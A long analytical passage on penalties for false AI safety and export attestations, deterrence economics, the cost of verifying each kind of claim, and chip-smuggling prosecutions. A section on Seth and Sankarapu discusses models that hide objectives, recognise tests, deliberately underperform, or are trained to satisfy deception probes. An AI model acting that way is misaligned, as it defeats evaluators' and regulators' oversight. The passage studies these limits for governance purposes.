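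The bill also does not specify whose knowledge counts. If an engineer knows that the twelfth test crashed but the executive who approves the report does not, the government would have to argue that the engineer's knowledge counts as the company's.

Under section 4(j), the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts separately. A false report that stayed online for 100 days could cost the developer up to $100 million. But the violation in section 4(e) is *making* the statement, and a developer could argue that it did this only once, on the day of publication. The government would reply that the developer keeps making the statement for as long as the report is online. The bill doesn't settle which reading is correct, so the maximum penalty in this example could be either $1 million or $100 million.

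Section 4 provides only for civil penalties and injunctions against the developer, but it could indirectly expose individuals to prison. A report that federal law requires and a federal department oversees fits the wording of section 1001 much better than one published under state law. It would fit better still if the developer also sent it to the Under Secretary. Prosecutors might therefore be able to charge a person who knowingly and wilfully put a material lie in the report.

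Section 4(k) also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement that lists their business names, offices, main owners and contacts. They must renew it every year, or earlier if the information materially changes or they transfer ownership of a frontier model. The penalty for false information is $10,000 a day, and the government doesn't have to prove that the developer knew it was false. The bill is therefore stricter about careless errors in this statement than in safety claims, though the penalty is far lower.

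A registration that developers renew when a model's ownership changes doesn't track who holds the weights. A developer could send copies to ten foreign data centres without renewing, because it would still own the model. Even after a sale, the statement identifies the developer and its owners but doesn't have to list everyone with a copy. New York's act has a similar registration, which developers renew every two years or when ownership of the model changes.

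The bill is still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Trahan is preparing another version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes.

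For false statements, the most important change to the bill may be in how it affects state law. The version introduced in July would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including risk transparency. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let states keep laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California and New York could then keep penalising large developers for careless false statements even if the federal law punished only knowing ones.

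### Anthropic's proposal for a separate confirmation

In July 2025, before any of the American laws took effect, Anthropic published a short outline called the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. It would require each frontier developer to write a safety framework and name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for carrying it out. Before deploying a frontier model, the company would also have to confirm separately that it had implemented the framework. It would then publish a certification that it was complying.

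A safety framework consists mostly of promises. The confirmation would add a claim about the past, which could be disproved from the company's records as soon as it was made. The American laws and the FRONTIER Act already require developers to follow their frameworks and to describe in their transparency reports the steps they took under those frameworks. But a developer that skipped a step could leave it out of the report. If a separate confirmation were required, the developer would have to stop the release, admit the gap or make a false statement.

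The outline does not require the named officer to sign the company's confirmation, or make the officer liable if it is false. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance. The FRONTIER Act requires only outside auditors and assessors to sign anything about safety.

The outline would prohibit "intentionally false or materially misleading" statements about compliance and let the attorney general seek civil penalties for material violations. But it would also give companies 30 days to correct a violation. That makes sense for a late filing but is much too generous for a deliberate lie, because a company could make a false confirmation, release the model, and correct the record only if someone caught it. By then the weights might be public. Limiting the correction period to honest mistakes would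 avoid this problem.

Anthropic has since put more weight on outside review. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models.

### How hard the tests must try

A developer can report its test results accurately and still reveal very little about whether its model is dangerous. Suppose two developers test whether their models can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. One asks its model 20 questions through the ordinary interface, where safety filters block many of the answers. The other removes the filters, gives its model search tools and pays biologists to work with it for a month. If neither finds a dangerous capability, both can truthfully publish the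 same result.

The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model gives dangerous help in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a team that tries 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.98 to the 20th power). A team that tries 200 times has less than a 2% chance of seeing none. If neither team saw any, both could truthfully say "We tested for this and found nothing", but only the second team's result would be good evidence that the model was safe.

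The American texts set no minimum for this effort. A large developer chooses its own risk thresholds and describes how it assesses them. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act don't specify how many attempts testers must make, whether they must switch off safety filters, or whether they must try fine-tuning the model to bring out a hidden ability. The developer doesn't have to put these details in its transparency report either.

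The reasonableness requirement in California and New York helps a little. If a developer announces that its model cannot help with a weapon after asking it only 20 questions, a court could find the statement unreasonable even if the developer believed it. It is safer for the developer to write "our assessment did not find this capability", which is true however weak the assessment was. The state would then have to show that the sentence was misleading, and under the FRONTIER Act it would also have to prove that the developer knew it was misleading. However, the Under Secretary can set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and could use that power to demand better tests.

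The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring evaluations of models with systemic risk to reflect the state of the art and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Under the code of practice, testers should also try to match the effort a realistic attacker could put into drawing out a dangerous ability. A developer that asked the model 20 questions through a filtered interface would struggle to claim it had met this standard, although experts will disagree about what a realistic attacker could do.

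### Statements that later become untrue

Unlike the export regulations, SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no general duty to correct a statement that was honest when written but later becomes misleading. They require a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model. Suppose a university laboratory discovers, a month after release, that a simple rewording of a request makes the model give the help that the developer's tests failed to find. The developer's report is now misleading, but these laws don't require a new one because the developer hasn't changed the model.

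The bans on false statements don't clearly cover a claim that was honest when the developer made it but that a later discovery shows to be false. The state laws exempt a statement that *was* made in good faith and *was* reasonable, and the past tense suggests that the test applies to the day the developer made it. If the developer repeats the claim in an interview after hearing of the discovery, it is making a new, dishonest statement. If it leaves the old report on its website, a court would have to decide whether it is still making the claim. The daily penalty in the FRONTIER Act raises the same question.

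The duty to report safety incidents wouldn't cover the discovery either, unless something worse had happened. In California and New York, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops this condition, so a developer would have to report the theft to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. But the report is confidential, and the developer doesn't have to correct a public statement that its weights are secure.

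Both New York's act and the FRONTIER Act require developers to keep their registrations up to date. New York can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information about its owners or offices, but no equivalent daily fine applies to an outdated safety claim.

For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would provide a partial remedy through the outside organisations that assess their safety measures. An assessor that concluded that a statement in the developer's response to an earlier assessment was no longer accurate would have seven days to notify the Under Secretary. The notice would not correct the public transparency report, and the requirement would not apply to smaller developers. The EU's rules are broader. Developers must keep their technical documentation up to date, and those that signed the code of practice must revise a model report when new evidence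 seriously undermines their reasons for accepting the risk.

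## How the cost of checking affects whether a statement can be trusted

A developer that lies in a safety report pays a fine only if somebody finds out. Checking a claim takes money, time and access, and some claims are far harder to check than others. How much a signed statement can be trusted therefore depends on how hard it is to check as well as on the maximum penalty.

### When the chance of a check is fixed

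The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of deterrence in 1968. His *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere. Offenders in this model have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in their costs and benefits.

For a false attestation, let g be the developer's gain if nobody checks the claim, and let F be its loss if somebody does. Let p be the chance of a check, and suppose for now that a check always exposes a lie. Lying then brings an expected gain of (1 − p)g and an expected loss of pF, so it doesn't pay when

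pF > (1 − p)g, which is the same as p > g/(g + F).

Suppose the invented developer can release its model two months early by reporting tests it never ran, and the head start is worth $100 million. If F is $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation in California, the regulator has to check more than 99% of reports to deter this. If F is $100 million, which the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty might reach after 100 days, it has to check just over half. If F is $900 million, about what the European Union could fine a company with €30 billion in turnover, it has to check a little over 10%.

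These numbers apply only if a developer caught lying also loses the $100 million, for instance because it has to withdraw the model. (In Becker's model, offenders keep what they gained, so his punishment corresponds to F + g.) If the only penalty is a $1 million fine, the developer keeps the $100 million and comes out $99 million ahead, so it would lie even if the regulator checked every report.

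Export penalties are better matched to the seller's gain, because the Bureau of Industry and Security can fine a company twice the value of the transaction. Leaving aside future orders, a seller cannot gain more from a sale than its price. If the seller had to give up that gain as well as pay the fine, checking slightly more than one sale in three would always be enough to deter it.

Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to let p fall close to zero and make the fine enormous. Raising p requires spending on investigators, courts and equipment, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing because the government receives what the offender pays. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so a start-up with $50 million in assets has no reason to fear a $900 million fine more than a $50 million one. People may also respond more to the chance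 of punishment than to its size. Becker cites this as a common view among judges, and studies of seven serious crimes usually found the same pattern. He explained it by supposing that offenders like risk, which may well be true of a chief executive who has staked the company's future on one model.

Becker's p is the chance of a conviction, which is lower than the chance of a check. Suppose a regulator examines half of all reports, detects a third of the false ones it examines, and can prove in half of those cases that the developer knew. The chance of punishment is then about 8%, which is too low to deter false reports even with the $900 million fine. Because these factors multiply, doubling the number of examinations has the same effect as doubling the share of false reports that examinations detect.

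### When the regulator decides whether to check

A regulator responds to what developers do, so the probability p shouldn't be treated as fixed, as it could be for rain, which doesn't depend on whether people carry umbrellas. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls treating a rational opponent as part of nature the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". His main example is a driver deciding whether to speed while the police decide whether to patrol.

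The same game applies to attestations. Checking a claim costs the regulator c, and catching a false claim is worth b to the regulator, where b is larger than c.

| | Regulator checks | Regulator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | Developer loses F; regulator gets b − c | Developer gains g; regulator gets 0 |
| Claim is true | Developer gets 0; regulator loses c | Both get 0 |

No combination of fixed choices is stable. If the regulator always checks, developers tell the truth, and the regulator pays for checks that never find a false statement. If it stops checking, developers start lying, which gives it a reason to check again. In the only equilibrium, the regulator sometimes checks and developers sometimes lie, both unpredictably, and neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

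Let x be the share of claims that are false. Each check brings the regulator xb on average and costs it c. The regulator would check everything if xb were larger than c and nothing if it were smaller, so in the mixed equilibrium xb = c, which gives x = c/b. The developer must also be indifferent between lying and telling the truth, which happens when the checking rate is g/(g + F), the threshold in the deterrence condition.

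The share of false claims, c/b, thus depends only on the regulator's costs and benefits, not on the size of the fine. If b is $10 million, 5% of claims are false when a check costs $0.5 million, and half are false when it costs $5 million.

A larger fine makes the regulator check less often. Suppose it receives 200 statements a year and each check costs $0.5 million, so that ten statements are false. With g at $100 million and F at $1 million, it checks about 198 statements for $99 million and catches nearly every lie. With F at $900 million, it checks only 20 for $10 million. Ten statements are still false, but the regulator catches one of them on average and misses the other nine. The higher fine saves the regulator $89 million but leaves everyone who relies on the statements worse off.

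Tsebelis shows that rewarding good behaviour fails in the same way. If a licensing office gave honest exporters faster service, it could check less often, and the share of false applications would return to its earlier level. He finds the same equilibrium when the players don't know each other's payoffs, and when they copy whatever worked last time. He reports the same result for two more complex versions of the game in a later article, *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993).

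The evidence from actual crime is weaker than the mathematics. Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter. He calls this indirect support, since a failure to measure an effect does not show that the effect is zero. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which presents another version of the game, uses findings mainly from Britain and concludes instead that severity may reduce offending, though less reliably than crime-prevention schemes. The result that fines have no effect is best read as a warning about regulators who adjust to what they find, and it need not hold for every regulator.

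Another assumption of the simple game is that every developer would lie if lying were profitable. Suppose instead that 70% never would, and that a check costs $5 million. Even if all the others lie, a check brings in only $3 million on average (30% of $10 million), so the regulator doesn't check anyone. At most 30% of claims are then false, compared with 50% in the original game, but the dishonest developers are never caught, and a larger fine makes no difference to them.

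### Making the fine matter again

The fine regains its effect if the regulator can commit to a checking rate. With F at $900 million, it could commit to checking 21 of the 200 statements every year, chosen at random, regardless of circumstances. Lying would no longer pay, so all 200 statements would be true, and the checks would cost $10.5 million. With F at $1 million, the regulator would have to commit to checking 199 statements, at a cost of almost $100 million. With this commitment, a larger fine makes complete deterrence cheaper, as in Becker's model.

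It is hard to keep a promise to check often. Tsebelis agrees that violations stop if the police patrol more than the equilibrium rate, but points out that the police will then want to patrol less. A regulator that has found nothing for three years will have trouble defending its budget, even if it found nothing because the checks were working. A legislature can help by writing the checking rate into law. The repealed AI diffusion rule did something similar by requiring approved data centres to have an outside assessment every year.

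There are so few frontier developers that a regulator might be able to check every report instead of a sample. Vishwarupe and colleagues count twelve leading AI companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Checking two reports a year from each at $5 million per report would cost $120 million, roughly the value of one early release in the example. If every lie were certain to be discovered and the developer then lost what it had gained, even a small fine would be enough to deter lying. Export officials cannot check everything so easily, because there are far more shipments and customers.

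Another remedy is to let the checker keep part of the fine. If it keeps a share s, catching a false claim is worth b + sF to it, and the share of false claims falls to c/(b + sF). With a $5 million check, a $10 million benefit b, a $900 million fine and a 10% share, false claims fall from 50% to 5/(10 + 90), or 5%. With a $1 million fine, the share of false claims would hardly change. This remedy follows from Tsebelis's advice that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the monitoring agency's payoffs.

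Paying the checker has risks that the formula leaves out. An inspector on commission has a reason to treat an ambiguous answer as a lie, or to spend all its time on the richest companies. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, reaches the opposite result from a variant of the same model. Committing to a checking rate looks safer where the law can enforce that commitment.

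### Checking only the statements that bring an advantage

A regulator can also save money by choosing which statements to check. The economist Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) studies this problem for loans and insurance. In its model, one party knows its own income and the other can find it out only through a costly audit. Before the income is known, the two agree on when an audit will take place and who will pay what.

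Suppose a firm owes an investor $110 million. If the contract let the firm pay less whenever it reported low earnings, without an audit, it would always report low earnings. So the payment has to be the same in every case where there is no audit. The best contract of this type is an ordinary debt, where the firm either pays the full $110 million without an audit or says it can't pay and is audited. A firm that earned $150 million gains nothing by claiming to have earned $60 million, because the claim would trigger an audit.

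The training threshold in the state laws works similarly. A developer that declares 3 × 10^26 operations takes on the duties of a frontier developer, so it has little reason to exaggerate, while one that declares 9 × 10^25 avoids those duties. The regulator can accept the higher figure and spend its money checking the lower one, skipping companies that clearly own too few chips to approach the threshold.

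Checking only the reports that bring an advantage saves much less on safety claims. Almost every developer that releases a model reports that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is also what a dishonest developer would report, so nearly all reports would need checking. Townsend also shows that random audits can do better than a fixed rule, which would help here, but he assumes that audits always reveal the truth and that the parties stick to the rule they agreed on. An investor who believes that only honest firms report low earnings would rather not pay for the audit, which is the same temptation the regulator faces in the inspection game.

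### The six claims in order of cost

The officer's six claims differ greatly in how hard they would be for an outsider to check. They are listed below from easiest to hardest. This order is a judgement, since the exact difficulty depends on the developer and its records.

| Claim | What an outsider has to do | Access needed | What can stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. This is the tested file | Compare two digital fingerprints | The delivered file, and a fingerprint recorded during testing | Whether the safety filters are the same |
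| 3. The developer ran twelve tests | Read the logs and compare them with computing records | Internal records | Whether an unfinished test counts |
| 2. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations | Reconstruct the total from chips, speed and time | Records of the whole training programme | Which training runs count |
| 4. The tests gave these results | Run the tests again | The model, the questions and the scoring rules | Whether the tests were any good |
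| 5. The model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon | Search for the ability with experts and special tools | The model without its filters, perhaps the weights | Whether more effort would have found it |
| 6. The recipient will do only medical research | Watch how the recipient uses the model for as long as it has it | The recipient's premises and records | What happens to copies elsewhere |

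Claim 1 is easy to check because the checker doesn't need to understand the model. A computer that reads one gigabyte a second can fingerprint a one-terabyte file in about 17 minutes. The developer could give the fingerprint to a regulator on the day of testing, and the foreign data centre could fingerprint the file it receives. Matching fingerprints show that the files are identical, though the regulator still has to trust that the developer fingerprinted the file it tested.

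Checking claim 3 takes longer, and a dishonest developer could forge a log. But tests use computing time, so a forger would also have to alter the records of the machines that supposedly ran them. Checking claim 2 requires even more records. A company with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, needs about 87 days to perform 3 × 10^26 operations. An inspector can compare those numbers with electricity bills and rental invoices, but a hidden training run at another site is harder to find.

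To check claim 4, the outsider has to rerun the test. On a test with 500 questions, two honest runs of the same model can easily differ by two or three percentage points because the model's answers vary, so only a larger gap points to a false report. The outsider also needs the test materials, but Vishwarupe and colleagues find that developers commonly withhold the questions or the scoring instructions. They report that the industry scored an average of 40 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. No major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, and without that information a reader can't tell whether a good score reflects skill or memorized answers.

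Claim 5 is different because a check can fail to expose a falsehood. If a check exposes a fraction q of false claims, the equilibrium share of false claims rises from c/b to c/(qb). The model described earlier gives dangerous help in 2% of attempts, so a regulator that tries 20 times has a 33% chance of seeing it. If the check costs $0.5 million and b is $10 million, the share of false claims would be 15% instead of 5%. If g and F were both $100 million, deterrence would require exposing more than half of all lies. The regulator could not do that with this test even if it checked every report.

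Claim 6 can be easy or nearly impossible to check, depending on what the recipient gets. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can look at the recipient's requests, and an official can count chips in a data centre, although one visit reveals little about what happens the next day. If the recipient gets the weights, an official can confirm that a copy is on the premises but not that there are no copies elsewhere. That is a claim of absence, like claim 5, and checking it takes work for as long as the weights are useful. Better hardware or cryptography might reduce that work.

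The high cost of a check would matter less if catching a false claim were worth more. A regulator that valued catching a false statement of claim 5 at $1 billion could spend $50 million on a check and still get the share of false claims down to 5%, provided the check always worked. The main problem with claims 5 and 6 is that a check can miss a false claim.

### Whether tests of behaviour can support a safety claim

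Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of ordinary testing can provide the safety evidence that laws increasingly require. This is evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and has limited power to cause a catastrophe. Developers and outside evaluators mostly rely on behavioural tests, in which they give the model tasks and look at its output. But a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one, so no score on such a test can prove the objective absent.

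The reasoning is sound for a model that hides perfectly, but more tests still help catch one that hides imperfectly. A model that recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves in all the others would have a 13% chance of getting through 200 independent tests unnoticed, and less than a 0.01% chance of getting through 1,000. This calculation depends on the tests being independent. If they all share some telltale feature, such as an unrealistic company name, a model that has learned the feature can pass every one, and the testers can't calculate how likely that is.

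Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a model has a capability, and for measuring bias or robustness within stated bounds. They are less clear about whether tests can show that a model lacks a capability, which is what claim 5 asserts. They say behavioural evidence is often adequate for "narrow capability bounds" but cannot support claims of "bounded catastrophic capability", and help with a biological weapon could come under either heading. Which one applies probably depends on why a test might miss the ability. Testers who didn't try hard enough can try harder, but trying harder in the same way may not help if the model deliberately performs badly.

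The second half of Seth and Sankarapu's title, that governance "now demands" these claims, is more doubtful. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and asked whether outsiders have enough access to check the claims each one presupposes. They gave California's SB 53 their worst rating because they think a meaningful risk report presupposes that the developer can rule out hidden objectives and loss of control. But the act only requires large developers to summarise their assessments and the results, and they acknowledge that a developer can comply without settling the underlying safety question. They also wrongly say that SB 53 has no civil penalties, and they checked only four of the 21 texts against the originals. Their criticism fits the EU's code of practice better, because a developer that signs it must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

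Their remedy is to look inside the model as well. An outside verifier would combine three kinds of evidence:

- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to recognise something like deception from the model's internal activity
- activation patching, in which researchers replace part of that activity to see whether the behaviour changes
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

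In one experiment, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, such a probe would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive response it caught. The researchers also had access to the model's internals, which independent verifiers usually lack.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial and do not want regulators to require these methods yet. The verifier would set minimum standards in advance, work inside secure hardware to keep the weights secret, and publish its verdict even if it could not reproduce the developer's result. They consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The full method is not yet feasible for the largest models. Developers might also learn to train models that satisfy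 the probe without being any safer. If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments ask for narrower claims.

Vishwarupe and colleagues reach a similar recommendation by a different argument. They describe an "evidential inversion" in which researchers can rerun an ordinary image-recognition result from public code and data, but can almost never rerun the evaluation behind a claim that a model is safe to release. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organisations evaluated the model. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment, and third parties could not reproduce the safety findings.

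Some of that secrecy is justified, since a good test of whether a model can help build weapons might itself help somebody build one. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to sort safety claims into three tiers. Authors would publish the evidence for ordinary claims and show sensitive evidence to a confidential panel. If they could not show the evidence even to the panel, they could mention the claim but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. NeurIPS can enforce this only on the papers it receives, so a developer can avoid the rule by publishing on its own website.

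A regulator could apply the same principle to attestations. Instead of claim 5, the officer would sign a statement such as: "We switched off the safety filters, made 200 attempts at each of these tasks, and recorded no answer above this threshold." She can know whether that is true, and an outsider with access can repeat the tests. The regulator, rather than the officer, would then make the hardest judgement, which is whether 200 attempts were enough to allow the release.

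## What happened when statements about AI were checked

Officials have checked statements about AI chips more often than statements about AI safety. They can visit a warehouse and look for a server, and a shipment leaves invoices and customs forms that prosecutors can compare. Most of the public evidence on false end-use statements therefore comes from criminal cases over chips, several of which are still ongoing.

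### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with it. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, senior vice president and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, as it said the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

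The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The buyer then allegedly had servers repackaged and shipped to China without a licence. The defendants and the buyer's executives are also accused of preparing false records that named the buyer as the end user, so that Super Micro's own staff would approve the orders.

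The alleged lie was therefore meant to deceive Super Micro's compliance team first. If the prosecutors are right, a board member knew the end-use claim was false, but the employees responsible for checking it did not. A compliance officer who repeated the claim to the Commerce Department would have made a false statement in good faith.

The compliance team checked the buyer's stock as well as the paperwork. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the team's August 2025 audit recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. In December, some of the same replicas were at a warehouse that the Commerce Department was about to inspect. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the indictment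 also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. The Justice Department calls the display of replicas an attempt to pass the inspection, so the officer may not have been deceived.

A count of servers can miss a false claim, just as a short safety test can miss a dangerous ability. The count confirms that 2,107 objects of the right shape are in the room, but not that any of them can compute. If the auditors had picked 20 machines at random and asked the buyer to run a calculation on each, they would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one replica, even if only one machine in ten was a replica (1 − 0.9^20).

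Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about a fifth of the $2.5 billion in orders, but it is a minimum for only a few weeks, so more of the servers may have gone somewhere other than where the paperwork placed them. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the buyer was based in Thailand and that the servers went to the Chinese company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

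### What Super Micro's own reviews found

Super Micro had already examined its exports once while the alleged scheme was running. In 2024 its auditor, EY, resigned mid-audit, and a board member led a review of 11 export transactions. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that the review found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion.

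The review could easily have missed the scheme by chance. The Wire China reports that one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025 came from the alleged front company. If one in 20 transactions also involved that company, a random sample of 11 would have had a 57% chance of missing it entirely (0.95 to the 11th power). The true chance depends on the number and size of the orders and on how the reviewers chose their sample. Even a reviewer who opened one of the buyer's files might have found nothing wrong, because the alleged false records were meant to satisfy such a reviewer.

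After the indictment, two independent directors led a second investigation with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. They examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers who had bought restricted products. In August 2026 the company announced that the investigators had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged smuggling. Liaw had left by then, so this finding did not cover him. The company also said it had dismissed or otherwise disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct.

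Both findings could be true even if the searches were poor, as could a developer's report of clean safety tests. The second search was probably better because the investigators knew which transactions to examine, but Gerut notes that the company published few details of what they found.

### Where the case stands

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). He faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious charge. His trial was moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that the company had received a grand jury subpoena, which could produce documents useful to his defence (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). EconoTimes reported on 1 December that his next court date is 3 May 2027. Chang remains a fugitive.

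Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His plea does not establish Liaw's guilt, and a jury may discount testimony from a witness who hopes for a shorter sentence.

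Super Micro says it was a victim of the scheme and has cooperated with the authorities. The Justice Department was still investigating the company in late November, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*.

Prosecutors originally charged Liaw with three crimes: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the government. The allegedly false documents are part of their evidence for those crimes, but none of the three is an ordinary false-statement charge. A count of only the prosecutions under section 1001, the general law on lies to the federal government, would therefore miss the largest case of alleged false end-use statements about AI chips.

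### Other chip cases

Taiwanese authorities are also pursuing cases. In July 2026 they detained four Super Micro employees for questioning about the company's sales to a technology firm. On 24 August prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, alleging that 74 of 130 servers reached China. These are still accusations, and the indictment is not evidence that the three defendants in New York are guilty.

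A Texas case offers firmer evidence of lying. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in 2025 to smuggling Nvidia chips, in what the local US attorney called the first conviction in an AI diversion case (KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025)). Hsu's shipping papers called the goods "computer servers" and similar things. He and his company had bought or tried to buy about $160 million worth of chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China and say investigators stopped about $100 million more.

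Hsu had also acknowledged in writing that he needed a licence to export the chips, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. His signature didn't stop him from exporting them, but it would have made it very hard for him to claim that he didn't know the rule, so a signed statement can help prove a lie even when it doesn't prevent one.

The supplier had reasons to look harder at Hao Global, which had been inactive for a decade before it began buying chips in October 2024 and operated from a vacant office suite. An exporter that saw these facts would have had to resolve its doubts before shipping abroad, but this sale took place inside the United States, so it needed no export licence. A false end-use claim can therefore begin with a domestic purchase.

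When prosecutors announced Hsu's plea, they also announced charges against two other men. They accused Fanyue Gong of arranging for workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and Benlin Yuan of helping to recruit people to inspect mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China. If the charge against Yuan is true, the inspectors were working for the people they should have been checking, so even an honest count of the chips would not have reached the government.

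Two more American cases concern the buyer and the destination. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Tampa accuse a supposed estate agency of acting as the buyer of chips for China, although it had never completed a property sale. In the Los Angeles case, the shipping papers named Malaysia or Singapore and appeared valid because neither destination required a licence when the goods left. An official who compared those papers with the rules would have found no violation without also learning what happened after the goods arrived.

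### Singapore and the limits of a declaration

Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that include fraud by false representation in buying servers. Each offence carries up to 20 years in prison. *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the July charges added alleged money laundering. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors use domestic fraud law to charge people and companies over the alleged false statements themselves.

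In *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang* (2026), the country's Ministry of Home Affairs describes a related case, in which servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. Police suspected that the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the companies' declarations. To check the declarations, the police needed records from the countries the servers had come from and the countries where they might have ended up.

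They didn't get all of them. The ministry complains that Super Micro offered "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to American authorities brought little help. But according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*, Super Micro says it has responded to every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed was never its customer.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence over the possibly inaccurate declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role in the company, and they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. Her account of her job was easier to check than a declaration about servers in another country, because the police could compare it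 with evidence about one company in Singapore and didn't need foreign records. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

American officials were also investigating Megaspeed. The case began with suspicious activity that the Commerce Department detected in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments summarised in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In June 2025 Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with Singapore police to check on the chips. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang, and an end-use visit is not itself a finding that a statement was false.

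### Why the cases don't give a rate of false statements

The same joint statement reports 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. This figure can't be turned into a rate of false statements without knowing how many end-use statements exporters and buyers made and how many false ones nobody noticed. The number of defendants may also differ from the number of false statements, since one person can sign many false forms and several people can help with the same one.

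The two departments report that monetary penalties in export cases have risen 18-fold compared with the Biden administration, but this does not show that people are lying more. A few very large settlements or a decision to assign more investigators could also produce that increase. Convictions do establish a minimum amount of lying.

End-use checks come closer to providing a rate, because officials also record the checks that found nothing wrong. The Commerce Department visits some buyers before it grants a licence and others after delivery. The State Department runs a similar programme, Blue Lantern, for weapons and other defence goods, and calls a result "unfavourable" when the facts don't match the application. Both departments choose cases largely by warning signs, such as an unfamiliar buyer or an unusual route. This is a sensible way to catch diversion, but it makes the results a poor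 measure of how often diversion happens.

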